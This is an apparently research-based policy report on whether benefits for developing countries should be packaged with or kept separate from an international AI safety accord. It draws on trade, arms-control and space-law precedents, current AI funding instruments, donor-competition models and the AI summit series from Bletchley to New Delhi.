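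No panel ever imposed a fine under NAFTA's side agreements on labour and the environment. Later American trade agreements put environmental clauses under the same dispute procedure as trade, and the treaty that replaced NAFTA in 2020 had chapters on both labour and the environment in its main text. Keeping these subjects in side agreements got NAFTA through Congress, but the weakness of those agreements gave their supporters a reason to want both subjects inside the next treaty.

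### European tariff cuts for treaty members

The EU's GSP+ scheme, which began in 2005, gives developing countries extra tariff cuts for joining human rights, labour and environmental conventions. It removes duties on about 66% of the EU's tariff categories for countries that ratify and effectively implement 27 listed conventions, according to GSP Hub's *GSP Plus*. Only members of the conventions can receive the benefit, and the conventions' own committees have no part in running the scheme.

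GSP+ has done little to win new members for the treaties it requires. *Impact of European Union Tariff Preferences on International Human Rights Treaties* (Máčaj, 2022) compares the year each beneficiary ratified the required treaties with the year it entered the scheme. With a few exceptions, the countries had taken on few or no new obligations. Most of the treaties were decades old, and many governments had joined them long before the tariff cuts were available. El Salvador is a well-known exception on labour rights, having ratified two conventions on trade union rights in 2006 when it stood to lose its preferences.

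GSP+ is also meant to make countries comply with the treaties they have signed, which ratification counts don't measure. The EU can threaten to withdraw the tariff cuts, and it suspended Sri Lanka's from 2010 to 2017 over human rights. *Is EU GSP+ Fostering Good Governance?* notes that the scheme's effect on compliance is also in doubt. The incentive ends when a country becomes too rich for GSP+ or gets a trade agreement with the EU, but its treaty duties continue.

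GSP+ has not expanded the conventions' mandates, but its list of conditions has grown. A regulation adopted in June 2026 raises the number of conventions to 32, effective January 2027, according to GSP Hub's *Conventions*. It also adds a faster procedure for withdrawing preferences in exceptionally grave cases, according to the EEAS's *The new EU Generalised Scheme of Preferences*. Keeping the benefits in a separate instrument did not protect beneficiaries from these changes, because the EU writes the list itself. An AI fund run by its donors could likewise begin by requiring membership of the safety accord and later add conditions on data policy or export controls.

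### Binding duties and voluntary help under Resolution 1540

The Security Council can impose duties on states without first getting their agreement. In April 2004, soon after the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's network for selling nuclear technology, it adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Assistance is voluntary. Countries that lack the expertise or money may ask for help, and others are invited to provide it. This is only a partial case of separation because the duties and the invitation are in one document, but any help comes from outside the resolution, through donors' own budgets and programmes.

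By 2022, 185 of 193 states had filed a first report on their laws, according to a briefing to the Security Council published by the United Nations. Far fewer used the voluntary measures. Only 35 states had submitted an action plan since 2007, and governments made six requests for help in 2020 and four in 2021. Poorer countries may still have needed help, because some received it through other programmes, and a government that cares little about the problem has little reason to ask for help.

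Resolution 1540's purpose has stayed the same, partly because each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a wider mandate. In November 2022 the council extended the life of the committee that monitors the resolution by ten years, as WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) reported. The resolution's legitimacy suffered, since several governments complained in 2004 that fifteen countries were making laws for the rest, and adding an offer of assistance did not address that complaint.

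### The space declaration and the Moon Agreement

Space law allows a comparison between putting benefits in a treaty and putting them in a resolution. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 says that countries should explore space for the benefit of all, but it doesn't say how. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its members to set up a system for sharing them fairly once mining became feasible, with special attention to developing countries. Fewer than twenty states belong to it. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, and Saudi Arabia left in 2024.

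In 1991 developing countries proposed a set of principles on sharing the benefits of space activity. Four years later Germany and France offered an alternative text, based on the idea that states should decide for themselves how to cooperate. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting *Declaration on International Cooperation in the Exploration and Use of Outer Space* without a vote on 13 December 1996. Developing countries got a statement that cooperation should take particular account of their needs, but the next paragraph says that states are "free to determine all aspects" of their participation.

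The 1996 declaration was easy to accept because it required nothing. It left the Outer Space Treaty unchanged. The treaty has more than 110 members today, but the declaration can hardly account for that, since all the main space powers had joined well before 1996. The declaration also promised no specific sum of money or satellite service, so recipients cannot show that anyone failed to deliver one.

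The Moon Agreement failed only partly because of its benefits clause. Nobody was close to mining the Moon, so most governments had little reason to ratify the agreement, whatever its terms. The spacefaring countries already had the rules they needed in the 1967 treaty, but they also objected to the common-heritage language, as the United States did in the Law of the Sea Convention. The comparison suggests that putting a contested promise in a resolution can keep it from endangering the main treaty but can also leave it with little substance.

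### Which cases resemble AI?

The table includes the Moon Agreement for contrast, as the one case with the benefit inside the treaty.

| Case | Type of link | Participation gained | Promise kept? | Main mandate unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Kyoto, 2004 | Political, and officially denied | Russia, which brought the protocol into force | Yes, though WTO entry took until 2012 | Yes |
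| Ukraine, 1994 | Signed package with staged exchanges | Ukraine, which also allowed START I to take effect | Fuel and aid yes, security assurances no | Yes |
| NAFTA, 1993 | Side agreements, tied to NAFTA by American law | Possibly the last votes in Congress | Weakly; no fines | Yes, until a broader treaty replaced it in 2020 |
| GSP+, since 2005 | One-way legal condition | Few new ratifications | Mostly; the EU can withdraw it | Yes, but the EU's own list grew |
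| Resolution 1540, 2004 | Binding duties with voluntary help | None needed, since it bound everyone | Little formal use | Yes |
| Space declaration, 1996 | None in law; added 29 years after the treaty | None visible | It promised nothing specific | Yes |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Benefit inside the treaty | Fewer than twenty members | No sharing system yet | Yes, but hardly used |

The last column is weaker evidence for separation than it looks. Nobody tried to add gas prices to the Kyoto Protocol or reactor fuel to START I, so their mandates never faced the pressure that an AI safety body could expect.

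**Ukraine** is the closest match for a host state that has something physical to give up. Kavara could move its universities' chips into a monitored site in batches and receive a block of computing time for each batch. It would keep more leverage than Ukraine did, because it could expel the inspectors or take its chips back if the deliveries stopped. A promise of access to whatever models exist in ten years would be more like the security assurances Ukraine received, and Kavara should value it accordingly. The main difference is the number of parties. Three presidents could settle Ukraine's terms together, while an AI package might need separate bargains with fifteen hosts, each comparing its terms with what the others received.

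The Kyoto bargain is a closer precedent for negotiating with a frontier state or a chip supplier than with a poor country. Russia was a large power that had a veto and wanted a trade concession. China would have a similar veto over a safety accord and would probably ask for looser American chip controls. More chips would make a safety accord easier to break, whereas cheap gas for Russian factories did little to help Russia break the climate treaty.

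Máčaj's discouraging result for GSP+ applies only partly to a new AI accord. The EU was rewarding membership of old treaties that most applicants had already joined. A new accord would start with no members, so an offer of cheap model access could influence a much larger share of decisions to join. The offer would still attract mainly countries that expected to comply easily.

Following the precedent of Resolution 1540, the Security Council could require every country to criminalise the use of AI to build biological weapons, if the United States and China agreed and the other three permanent members did not object. Limits on the AI models that states themselves may train would probably be harder to pass this way. The permanent members accepted 1540 partly because it was aimed at terrorists and placed few limits on their own weapons programmes.

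The **space declaration** most resembles the UN's existing resolutions on AI, which express broad agreement on sharing benefits without committing anyone to pay. However, AI is easier to share than space technology. Few developing countries could have used a rocket in 1996, but a ministry in Kavara can use computing time or a subscription to a frontier model within days, so a government that wanted to provide them would have no technical reason to wait.

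Judging by **NAFTA**, the accord may be hardest to ratify in Washington. A side agreement that protected American companies' secrets during inspections might win over an undecided senator, but a fund for African universities probably would not.

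## Which AI benefit-sharing instruments exist, and are any tied to safety?

Governments and development banks have been creating AI benefit instruments since 2024 without waiting for a safety accord. Most have little funding. None is known to require of recipients what an accord would, such as declaring large training runs or admitting inspectors. American export licences for advanced chips come closest, because they oblige some buyers to meet security and reporting rules.

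### What a donor can share

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and colleagues sort benefit-sharing by what is shared. A donor can share the resources used to develop AI (computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods). It can share access to finished systems through ordinary apps, interfaces that let local developers build on a model, or models that anyone can download. It can also share money, for example part of AI companies' profits or of the tax on them.

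A donor can enforce a condition on some of these instruments much more easily than on others. A company can cut off a hosted model in minutes, and a fund can hold back its next payment, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the general problems with benefit-sharing, and think it should particularly worry countries that want technological independence. Kavara's government would rather own chips than rent access, largely because a donor can withdraw rented access more easily. A donor who cared about compliance would prefer to rent out access for the same reason.

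No international instrument yet shares AI profits or AI tax revenue. The money in existing programmes is ordinary aid, lending and investment, so it does not grow automatically as AI companies earn more.

### Resolutions and a proposed fund at the UN

The UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding AI resolutions in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the one in March, which Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes as the Assembly's first on regulating AI. It called for an end to the use of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law and for helping developing countries gain access to the technology. China led the July resolution, on building developing countries' capacity. Each country supported the other's resolution. Neither resolution offered money or required recipients to do anything in return.

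That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. It provided for a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue, and asked Secretary-General António Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity in developing countries. In a 2025 report, he proposed a global fund. In India in February 2026, he said its target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue.

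The AI fund was still a proposal in July 2026, when the South Centre backed it. Its $3 billion target would cover the modest offers to 120 countries in the earlier budget example, which cost $240 million a year, for more than twelve years. But the fund has no list of payers, whereas the ozone treaty's members agreed on who would pay when they agreed on a budget.

The 40-member scientific panel has made more progress. In November 2026 it published a brief on capacity, which the UN Innovation Network summarises in its *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, and that specialised applications in health and agriculture have already brought documented gains. Besides computing power and training courses, countries need relevant data, working institutions and people who can evaluate AI systems.

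The panel found that models perform much worse in many languages with little training data, and that users can get around the safety protections more easily in some of those languages. It recommends tests written with native speakers. A fund for such tests in Hausa or Quechua would make models more useful to speakers of those languages and reveal weaknesses that anyone with translation software could exploit. Frontier states would therefore have their own safety reasons to pay for the tests, whether or not the recipient had joined an accord.

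### The divided vote of November 2026

States agreed easily in 2024 but split in late November 2026, when the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from a UN press release reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian media reported 42 abstentions.

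The draft had 13 paragraphs and was co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). It left out military AI. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, reports that the draft affirmed a central coordinating role for the UN and supported the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It also endorsed capacity-building, technology transfer and "digital sovereignty", roughly a country's control over its own digital systems.

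Few of the recorded objections concerned helping poor countries. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies, and RAPSI reports that negotiators had argued over its emphasis on open-source AI. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, however, said that some states had opposed giving priority to developing countries and expressing concern that a few companies and countries control the technology.

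Developing countries also split over the AI draft. It received 79 votes in favour, while at the same session the committee approved a text on trade and development by 134 votes to three. Zambia abstained on the AI draft because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue. Mexico voted for it but asked governments to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue.

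In February, only the United States and Paraguay voted against the scientific panel, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). That vote was on a different question, and Russia's sponsorship probably reduced support for the November draft, so the rise from two opponents to 57 doesn't show that support for benefit-sharing collapsed. The November vote is more useful as a lesson in drafting, because even a non-binding text with no money in it split the committee once it touched on which UN process should deal with AI. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

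For a parallel-track package, a UN resolution would be a less convenient benefit-sharing instrument than the 1996 space declaration was. It would need to avoid institutional questions, and Zambia's abstention suggests that some of the intended beneficiaries now want money as well as declarations.

### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an independent intergovernmental body headquartered there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the signatories, and AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also names Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier.

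Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres attended the signing and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. The offer of a seat may be much of the attraction for developing countries, which have asked for a say in the rules and get one from the start as founding members.

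The organisation's stated aims cover both development and governance, including making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", so in that respect it looks more like the single-treaty design than one half of a parallel-track package. However, neither Xinhua report mentions a budget, a list of benefits or a required safety standard for members. If China later reserves computing time or training for members, countries will qualify by joining the organisation rather than by accepting limits on dangerous AI.

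### Money for Africa

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. It will begin in five African countries and expand to twenty by the end of 2027, according to UNDP (2026). In each country, staff will look for ways AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for financing, and bring investors together to fund them.

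The partners aim to "orchestrate" $1 billion a year for a decade, although the initiative's name suggests a $10 billion fund. They believe the capital already exists among governments, development lenders and private investors, and in October they were still inviting those investors to join. Divided among twenty countries, that would be $50 million each per year, more than the $36 million that would have brought Kavara in as a safe haven. The comparison overstates the initiative's value, because a private investment that must earn a return is worth much less to a government than a grant of the same size. UNDP's announcement contains no safety condition.

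At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the United Arab Emirates pledged $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. The UAE, a donor here, is also one of the host states that backers of a safety accord would most want to recruit. G20 leaders also welcomed AI for Africa, a voluntary initiative on computing power, skills and data, but gave it no budget. The United States boycotted the summit.

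### American export packages

American policy treats access to AI mainly as an export. In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote packages of chips, models, applications and security measures sold by groups of American companies. The foreign customer pays, and federal agencies can help with loans and guarantees. The order's stated purpose was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Such exports still count as benefit-sharing if they widen access, and Dennis and colleagues include geopolitical advantage among the usual motives for sharing. But the packages are a poor option for countries that cannot afford them.

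The chips in these packages remain subject to export controls, which do impose some conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, on condition that both meet strict security and reporting requirements. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 had gone further. The two companies signed a binding assurance agreement, developed with the US and Emirati governments, that covered security and responsible AI. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

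These terms show that a host will accept outside requirements in return for chips. But their main purpose is to keep the hardware away from China, and the reports go to the US government. A data centre could follow every rule in its export licence and still carry out a training run that an accord would forbid. Some of the record-keeping would carry over to an accord, since an operator that already tracks its chips and customers has less to do when inspectors arrive. But China would be very unlikely to accept an American licensing office as the inspector.

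### Shared computing power

India has gone furthest in treating computing power as a public service. Its national programme gives local researchers and companies access to more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most AI runs on) at subsidised prices. At India's AI summit in February 2026, officials described Maitri, a proposed platform for countries to share computing power, data and models. It would be voluntary and non-binding, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026).

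The Kenyan technologist Shikoh Gitau told the session that Africa needs an estimated 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, of which about 5% was available. Running 285 chips all year would meet the full need. That is less than 1% of what India's 38,000 chips could provide, and about 4% of the computing in a single training run of 10²⁶ operations. If a GPU-hour rents for $3, meeting the need would cost $7.5 million a year, slightly less than the $8 million benefit offered to Kavara alone in the earlier example.

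The estimate is probably low, because people who have never had access to a large cluster do not plan projects that need one. Even ten times as much would cost a frontier state little. Gitau was negotiating with UNDP in Italy for 1.5 million GPU-hours, and found that a specific number made such discussions easier than a general request for more chips. A benefit instrument could also specify a number of GPU-hours, so that the recipient can count what the donor delivers, much as Ukraine counted its fuel deliveries.

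Computing hours alone would not do much. Martin Tisné, whose public-interest fund Current AI began in 2025 with $400 million from France, foundations and companies, warned the session about "white elephant" data centres that stand idle because nobody nearby has the data or skills to use them. Nigeria ranks first in Gitau's index of demand but has trouble with electricity supply. Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance said that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds made it impractical for countries as far apart as India and Indonesia to share computing. Such delays are a serious problem for services that must respond instantly, but not for a university training a model overnight. Laws that keep data within a country's borders may be harder to get around than the delays.

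The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposed a similar scheme before the summit. The scheme would use India's supercomputers to host multilingual models, train officials and developers, and provide computing credits to partner countries. Its safety and consent standards would apply to the shared models and data, but a country would not have to promise anything about its own AI development to receive credits.

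### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Who pays | Money | Recipients | Legal form | Safety commitment required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions and Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Nobody named | None | All states, especially developing ones | Non-binding texts | No |
| Proposed UN fund | Voluntary donors | Target of $3 billion | Developing countries | Proposal | None proposed |
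| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not announced | Not announced | Members | Agreement between states | None announced |
| AI 10 Billion | Public and private investors | Goal of $1 billion a year | Five African countries, later twenty | Development partnership | None announced |
| Emirati pledge, 2025 | United Arab Emirates | $1 billion pledged | African countries | National aid programme | None announced |
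| American export packages | Buyers, with federal loans and guarantees | No fixed sum | Approved foreign buyers | Sales contracts and export licences | Chip security and reporting, but no limits on AI development |
| India's public computing | India | Over 38,000 GPUs | Indian users | National programme | No |
| Maitri | Not settled | Not announced | Any willing country | Voluntary platform, proposed | No |
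| Current AI | France, foundations, companies | $400 million to start | Public-interest AI projects | Non-profit partnership | None announced |

Donors publish targets far more readily than they report their spending. A host state would have very little evidence of past delivery with which to estimate *p*, its chance of receiving a promised benefit.

### Two tracks and no package

Today's arrangement is closest to unlinked tracks, one of the five designs set out at the start. Even that label overstates the safety track, which so far consists of a US-China incident channel and some discussion at the UN. Nobody offered the benefits in exchange for anything on the safety track.

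The diplomacy of September 2026 followed the same pattern. In the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Joris de Mooij describes AI governance as moving at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, the US-China incident deal and the UN's universal processes. AI came up in 128 of the 194 General Assembly speeches that month, often with equitable access as a theme, yet the incident deal contained nothing for the countries that raised it. De Mooij thinks these efforts might eventually come together in the UN processes. Dennis and colleagues had earlier suggested the Global Dialogue as a forum for benefit-sharing, but US resistance to "global governance" makes the Dialogue an unlikely place to negotiate the safety half of a package.

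If Kavara is in Africa, it could pursue most of the instruments in the table at once. It could join China's organisation, apply to AI 10 Billion, ask the Emirates for a grant and buy American chips on credit. The chip licence might require guards, audits and a customer list. Nothing would require Kavara to disclose a large training run by a foreign tenant, and it would get no more money for promising to do so.

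Each unconditional benefit programme that starts before the accord uses up a possible inducement to join it, which makes a later package harder to build. A frontier state that wanted to link the two tracks would have to offer new benefits or put conditions on benefits that countries already receive. Recipients would reasonably see new conditions on existing benefits as a threat to take something away. Holding programmes back to avoid this problem would have a serious drawback, however, because it would delay help to poor countries for the sake of a treaty that may never exist.

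### What competition between donors does to conditions

Kazakhstan is a founding member of China's organisation, and in November 2025 it also announced a deal worth up to $2 billion for Nvidia chips. Competition between the United States and China is an opportunity for a country in that position, but it means that anyone trying to attach a safety condition must offer more in return.

Suppose the accord's members offer Kavara computing time worth $8 million a year if it joins, and a rival offers a similar service worth $6 million with no condition. Kavara needs only one of them. Joining would cost it $10 million and bring extra safety worth $4 million. Without the rival's offer, Kavara would join, because its gains would total $12 million. With that offer, joining gains it only the $2 million difference between the services plus the $4 million of safety, which is less than its cost. The members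 would then have to offer computing time worth more than $12 million to persuade it to join. Each dollar of unconditional help raises the amount they must offer by a dollar, unless the two offers are different enough for Kavara to want both.

The donors could avoid this by setting the same condition. Whether they would stick to it depends on what they value. Suppose supplying Kavara is worth 6 to a donor, in sales and influence, and two donors offering equal terms get 3 each. Kavara's membership of the accord is worth *a* to each donor.

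| | China sets the condition | China drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **United States sets the condition** | 3 + *a* each | United States 0, China 6 |
| **United States drops it** | United States 6, China 0 | 3 each |

If *a* is less than 3, each donor does better by dropping the condition, whatever the other does. If *a* is more than 3, both will keep it as long as each trusts the other to do the same. Without that trust, both drop it, because a donor that sets the condition alone gets nothing.

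For most poor countries *a* is close to zero, because they have no data centre that the accord would cover. The frontier states will compete for their goodwill, so a safety condition on aid to them is unlikely to last. A host state's membership is worth much more, but so is its business, because countries with large data centres are the best customers for chips. The condition can hold for host states only if both frontier governments worry more about an uninspected data centre than about losing half of a very large contract.

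Research on ordinary aid supports the same conclusion. Thad Dunning found in 2004 that Western aid to African countries had a small positive effect on democracy, but only after the Cold War, when donors could threaten to withdraw it without pushing the recipient toward the Soviet Union. Diego Hernandez's 2017 study of World Bank loans to African countries from 1980 to 2013 found that borrowers received about 15% fewer conditions for each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. Neither result proves that an AI condition would fail, because the United States and China might both want Kavara inspected, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about democracy.

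In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped most countries' imports of advanced chips, with higher limits for data-centre operators that met American security standards. Microsoft warned that the rule would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, partly because treating dozens of countries as second-tier would have damaged relations with them. The licences for G42 and Humain later that year applied security requirements to individual buyers instead.

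Those buyers accepted the requirements because they wanted Nvidia's best chips and no Chinese company could supply an equivalent. Conditions on access to models are weaker, since a country that dislikes the terms of an American service can download an open model and run it on whatever hardware it has. A safety condition is most likely to work if it is attached to the supply of advanced chips to host states while the United States still leads in making them.

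## Does separation stop a safety body's mandate from growing?

Under a parallel-track design, the safety body would begin with a short list of tasks and no development programme. Its members and staff could still add tasks later, often without amending the accord.

### How mandates grow

The World Bank is the usual example of a mandate that grew. Governments founded it in 1944 to lend for postwar reconstruction and then for development, and its early loans paid for railways, ports and power plants. In *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (Foreign Affairs, 2001), Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the bank, describes how it later took on emergency lending after the Asian financial crisis, rebuilding in the Balkans and loans to fight AIDS in Africa. The bank had money and able staff, so each request made sense on its own. Every programme also acquired supporters who resisted closing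 it, so tasks were easier to add than to remove.

Moisés Naím argued in a 1999 Carnegie Endowment article that the bank's goals multiplied partly because there was no agreement on its basic mission. A safety accord with a clear purpose should be less prone to this, at least while the founding governments remember what they intended the accord to do.

Staff can widen a mandate too. Economists have often assumed that officials want bigger budgets and broader responsibilities. Barnett and Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), agree that officials care about resources but doubt that this explains most of what they do. Many NATO officials, for example, opposed the alliance's expansion. Barnett and Finnemore put more weight on professional beliefs. For example, international officials who train police in a new democracy soon conclude that the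 police need working courts, the courts need lawyers and the lawyers need a code of law.

AI inspectors could follow a similar path. If they found a badly secured data centre in Kavara, the invented host state, they might recommend security training, then a national AI regulator, then university courses to train staff for the regulator. The safety body would end up running a development programme without anyone having decided that it should.

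Vague aims make it easier for a mandate to grow because officials can reinterpret them. Einhorn explains that the World Bank presented social goals as inputs to economic growth, which its charter already covered. For example, it justified educating girls in Pakistan by the economic returns. Barnett and Finnemore describe how the UN Security Council similarly stretched "security" to include human rights abuses in apartheid South Africa. Like most expansions of a mandate, this served a good cause. In an AI accord, "catastrophic harm" could come to include mass unemployment.

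A mandate can also grow through bargaining, when members whose votes are needed for a safety decision ask for a new topic in return. Suppose the safety body has to lower its compute threshold every two years to keep up with better training methods, and each change needs a two-thirds vote. Each change is worth 3 to a frontier state over the two years before it goes out of date. Members without large data centres hold the deciding votes, and each time they ask for a new permanent agenda item, such as AI and employment. Each item reduces the frontier state's benefit by 1 in every two-year round from then on.

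A government that looks only four years ahead sees a gain of 3 and a cost of 2, so it agrees every time. But the old items stay on the agenda, so its net gain falls from 2 in the first round to 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3 in the next five. After six rounds it is 3 worse off than if it had never traded.

A separate fund could prevent this by giving members something else to ask for. If each vote cost the frontier state a one-off grant worth 2, it would gain 1 per round, or 6 over the same period. This only works if the members would rather have the money than a say in AI policy.

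### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits since 2023 are the closest AI diplomacy has come to testing whether a narrow agenda lasts. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain, focused on the most advanced models. According to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), participants were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the loss of human control. They also welcomed efforts to help developing countries build AI capacity, but they limited their agenda for later work to frontier risk.

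In Seoul six months later, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", but the safety content became more precise. Ministers named specific dangers, including models that help terrorists make biological weapons and models that copy themselves without human approval. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that they also hoped to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in France. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* describes the safety debate as having shrunk by Seoul, which is hard to reconcile with the ministers' text.

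France renamed its summit the AI Action Summit. The February 2025 statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has six main priorities, starting with wider access to AI. A short paragraph on safety praises the earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there, but does not mention thresholds.

The New Delhi summit went further in February 2026. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and access to AI resources, but does not contain the words "safety" or "frontier". The section closest to safety, on "secure and trusted AI", takes note of a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks.

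| Summit | Countries endorsing | African countries | United States | China | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Agenda for joint work on frontier risk |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 | 3 | Yes | No | Named dangers and a plan for thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | 7 | No | Yes | One short paragraph |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 | 12 | Yes | Yes | Voluntary security tools |

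The European Union endorsed all four texts. The New Delhi figure includes late additions reported in Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026), which gives a total of 91, including international organisations.

### Did development topics push safety out?

In the table, the summits gained countries as they lost safety content, but this may not be a simple trade. Bletchley was a closed event, so its list of 28 countries partly reflects whom Britain invited. The later texts also asked less of endorsers. New Delhi's voluntary frameworks required almost nothing of governments, and 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries supported them.

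Paris doesn't fit the pattern. Its text was much broader than Bletchley's, but six of the 28 original countries did not sign it, including the United States and Britain. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), reports that Britain wanted more clarity on global governance and harder thinking about national security. Many observers attribute the American refusal partly to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. The wider agenda brought in more African governments but may have helped drive away the United States, the most important frontier state.

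Other things changed between Seoul and Paris. Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as US president, and his vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The Times reported that American officials wanted the statement to leave out existential risk, the environment and the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the UN but not existential risk.

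The hosts had their own aims too. Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, while talks on security threats took place away from the main event, in hotels around the city. India then focused its summit on development and inclusion, according to Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes New Delhi as continuing a shift towards innovation and national AI champions that began in Paris. Companies from rich countries had as much to gain from that shift as poor countries did.

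Seoul is the best clue to the effect of development topics alone, because the summit added inclusivity to the agenda while the Biden administration was still in office. The safety commitments became stronger there, then faded after the American government and the hosts' priorities had changed. This suggests that development topics were not the main reason they faded, though four summits are weak evidence.

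Safety work also continued elsewhere. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* lists AI safety and testing among the themes of several New Delhi discussions. Scientists published another edition of the International AI Safety Report in 2026, and the United States and China agreed on their incident channel that September, independently of the summits.

People still disagree about whether the change was a loss. Research ICT Africa credits New Delhi with challenging the narrow agendas of earlier summits, though it asks what the long list of endorsements will mean for governance led by the Global South. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* predicted that the lack of focus would prevent concrete results. Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned in 2025 against trying to restore Bletchley's goals at the Indian summit, arguing that mixing extreme risk with other issues would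 produce weak results on all of them. He recommended a dedicated process for safety and thought the United States would be more likely to support a narrow one.

However, Bletchley was already a dedicated process. As Ó hÉigeartaigh notes, the UN, the OECD and the G20 were working on AI's wider social effects and on benefit-sharing at the same time. France still widened the summit's agenda fifteen months later. A supporter of the parallel-track design could reply that the other forums had little money, and that the summits had no treaty, budget or staff. The next host could change the subject by planning a different event, whereas a safety body's members would at least have to vote.

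### What 647 environmental agreements show

Mandates have grown in many treaties that do have such rules. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. It compares the trade provisions in each agreement with how often members amended it and how many countries joined after it took effect. The analysis uses Poisson regression, a method for counts, and adjusts for each agreement's age and length.

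In the study's baseline estimates, each additional provision that restricts trade, such as a ban on imports from non-members, was associated with about 23% more amendments and 15% more accessions. Provisions that free up trade had no clear association with either.

The researchers propose two explanations. Restrictions create businesses that profit from the rules and lobby for stricter ones, as makers of CFC substitutes did after the Montreal Protocol. Restrictions also hurt businesses in countries outside the agreement. When members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of fish caught by non-members' ships, shipowners in Belize, Honduras and Panama pressed their governments to join.

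An AI accord whose members refused to sell advanced chips to outsiders would be a restrictive agreement of this sort. Companies that audit models would have a commercial reason to lobby for more audits. The accord's rules might therefore multiply even if no developing country asked it for anything, and a separate benefit fund would not prevent that.

In the study, agreements with a funding mechanism attracted about two and a half times as many later accessions as those without one, but had only about half as many amendments. The amendment estimate is imprecise (significant only at the 10% level), so it doesn't show that funding keeps a treaty narrow, but it counts against the assumption that funding usually makes a treaty's rules grow.

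Amendments are an imperfect measure of mission creep, however. Adding a species to a treaty's list of protected animals counts as an amendment but doesn't extend the treaty to a new subject. In a random sample of 183 amendments, the researchers found that about 60% clearly improved environmental governance and another 30% probably did, by strengthening either protection or the institutions. They did not record how many took a treaty into a new subject. They also left out separate protocols and the decisions members take at conferences, which are how a safety body's agenda would most easily grow.

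Selection effects are a concern here too, because negotiators who expect a problem to spread may both write trade restrictions into the treaty and plan to amend it often. The association with accessions falls by more than half once the researchers account for the number of founding members. Only five of the agreements deal with weapons, the subject closest to catastrophic AI risk, and those five hardly changed.

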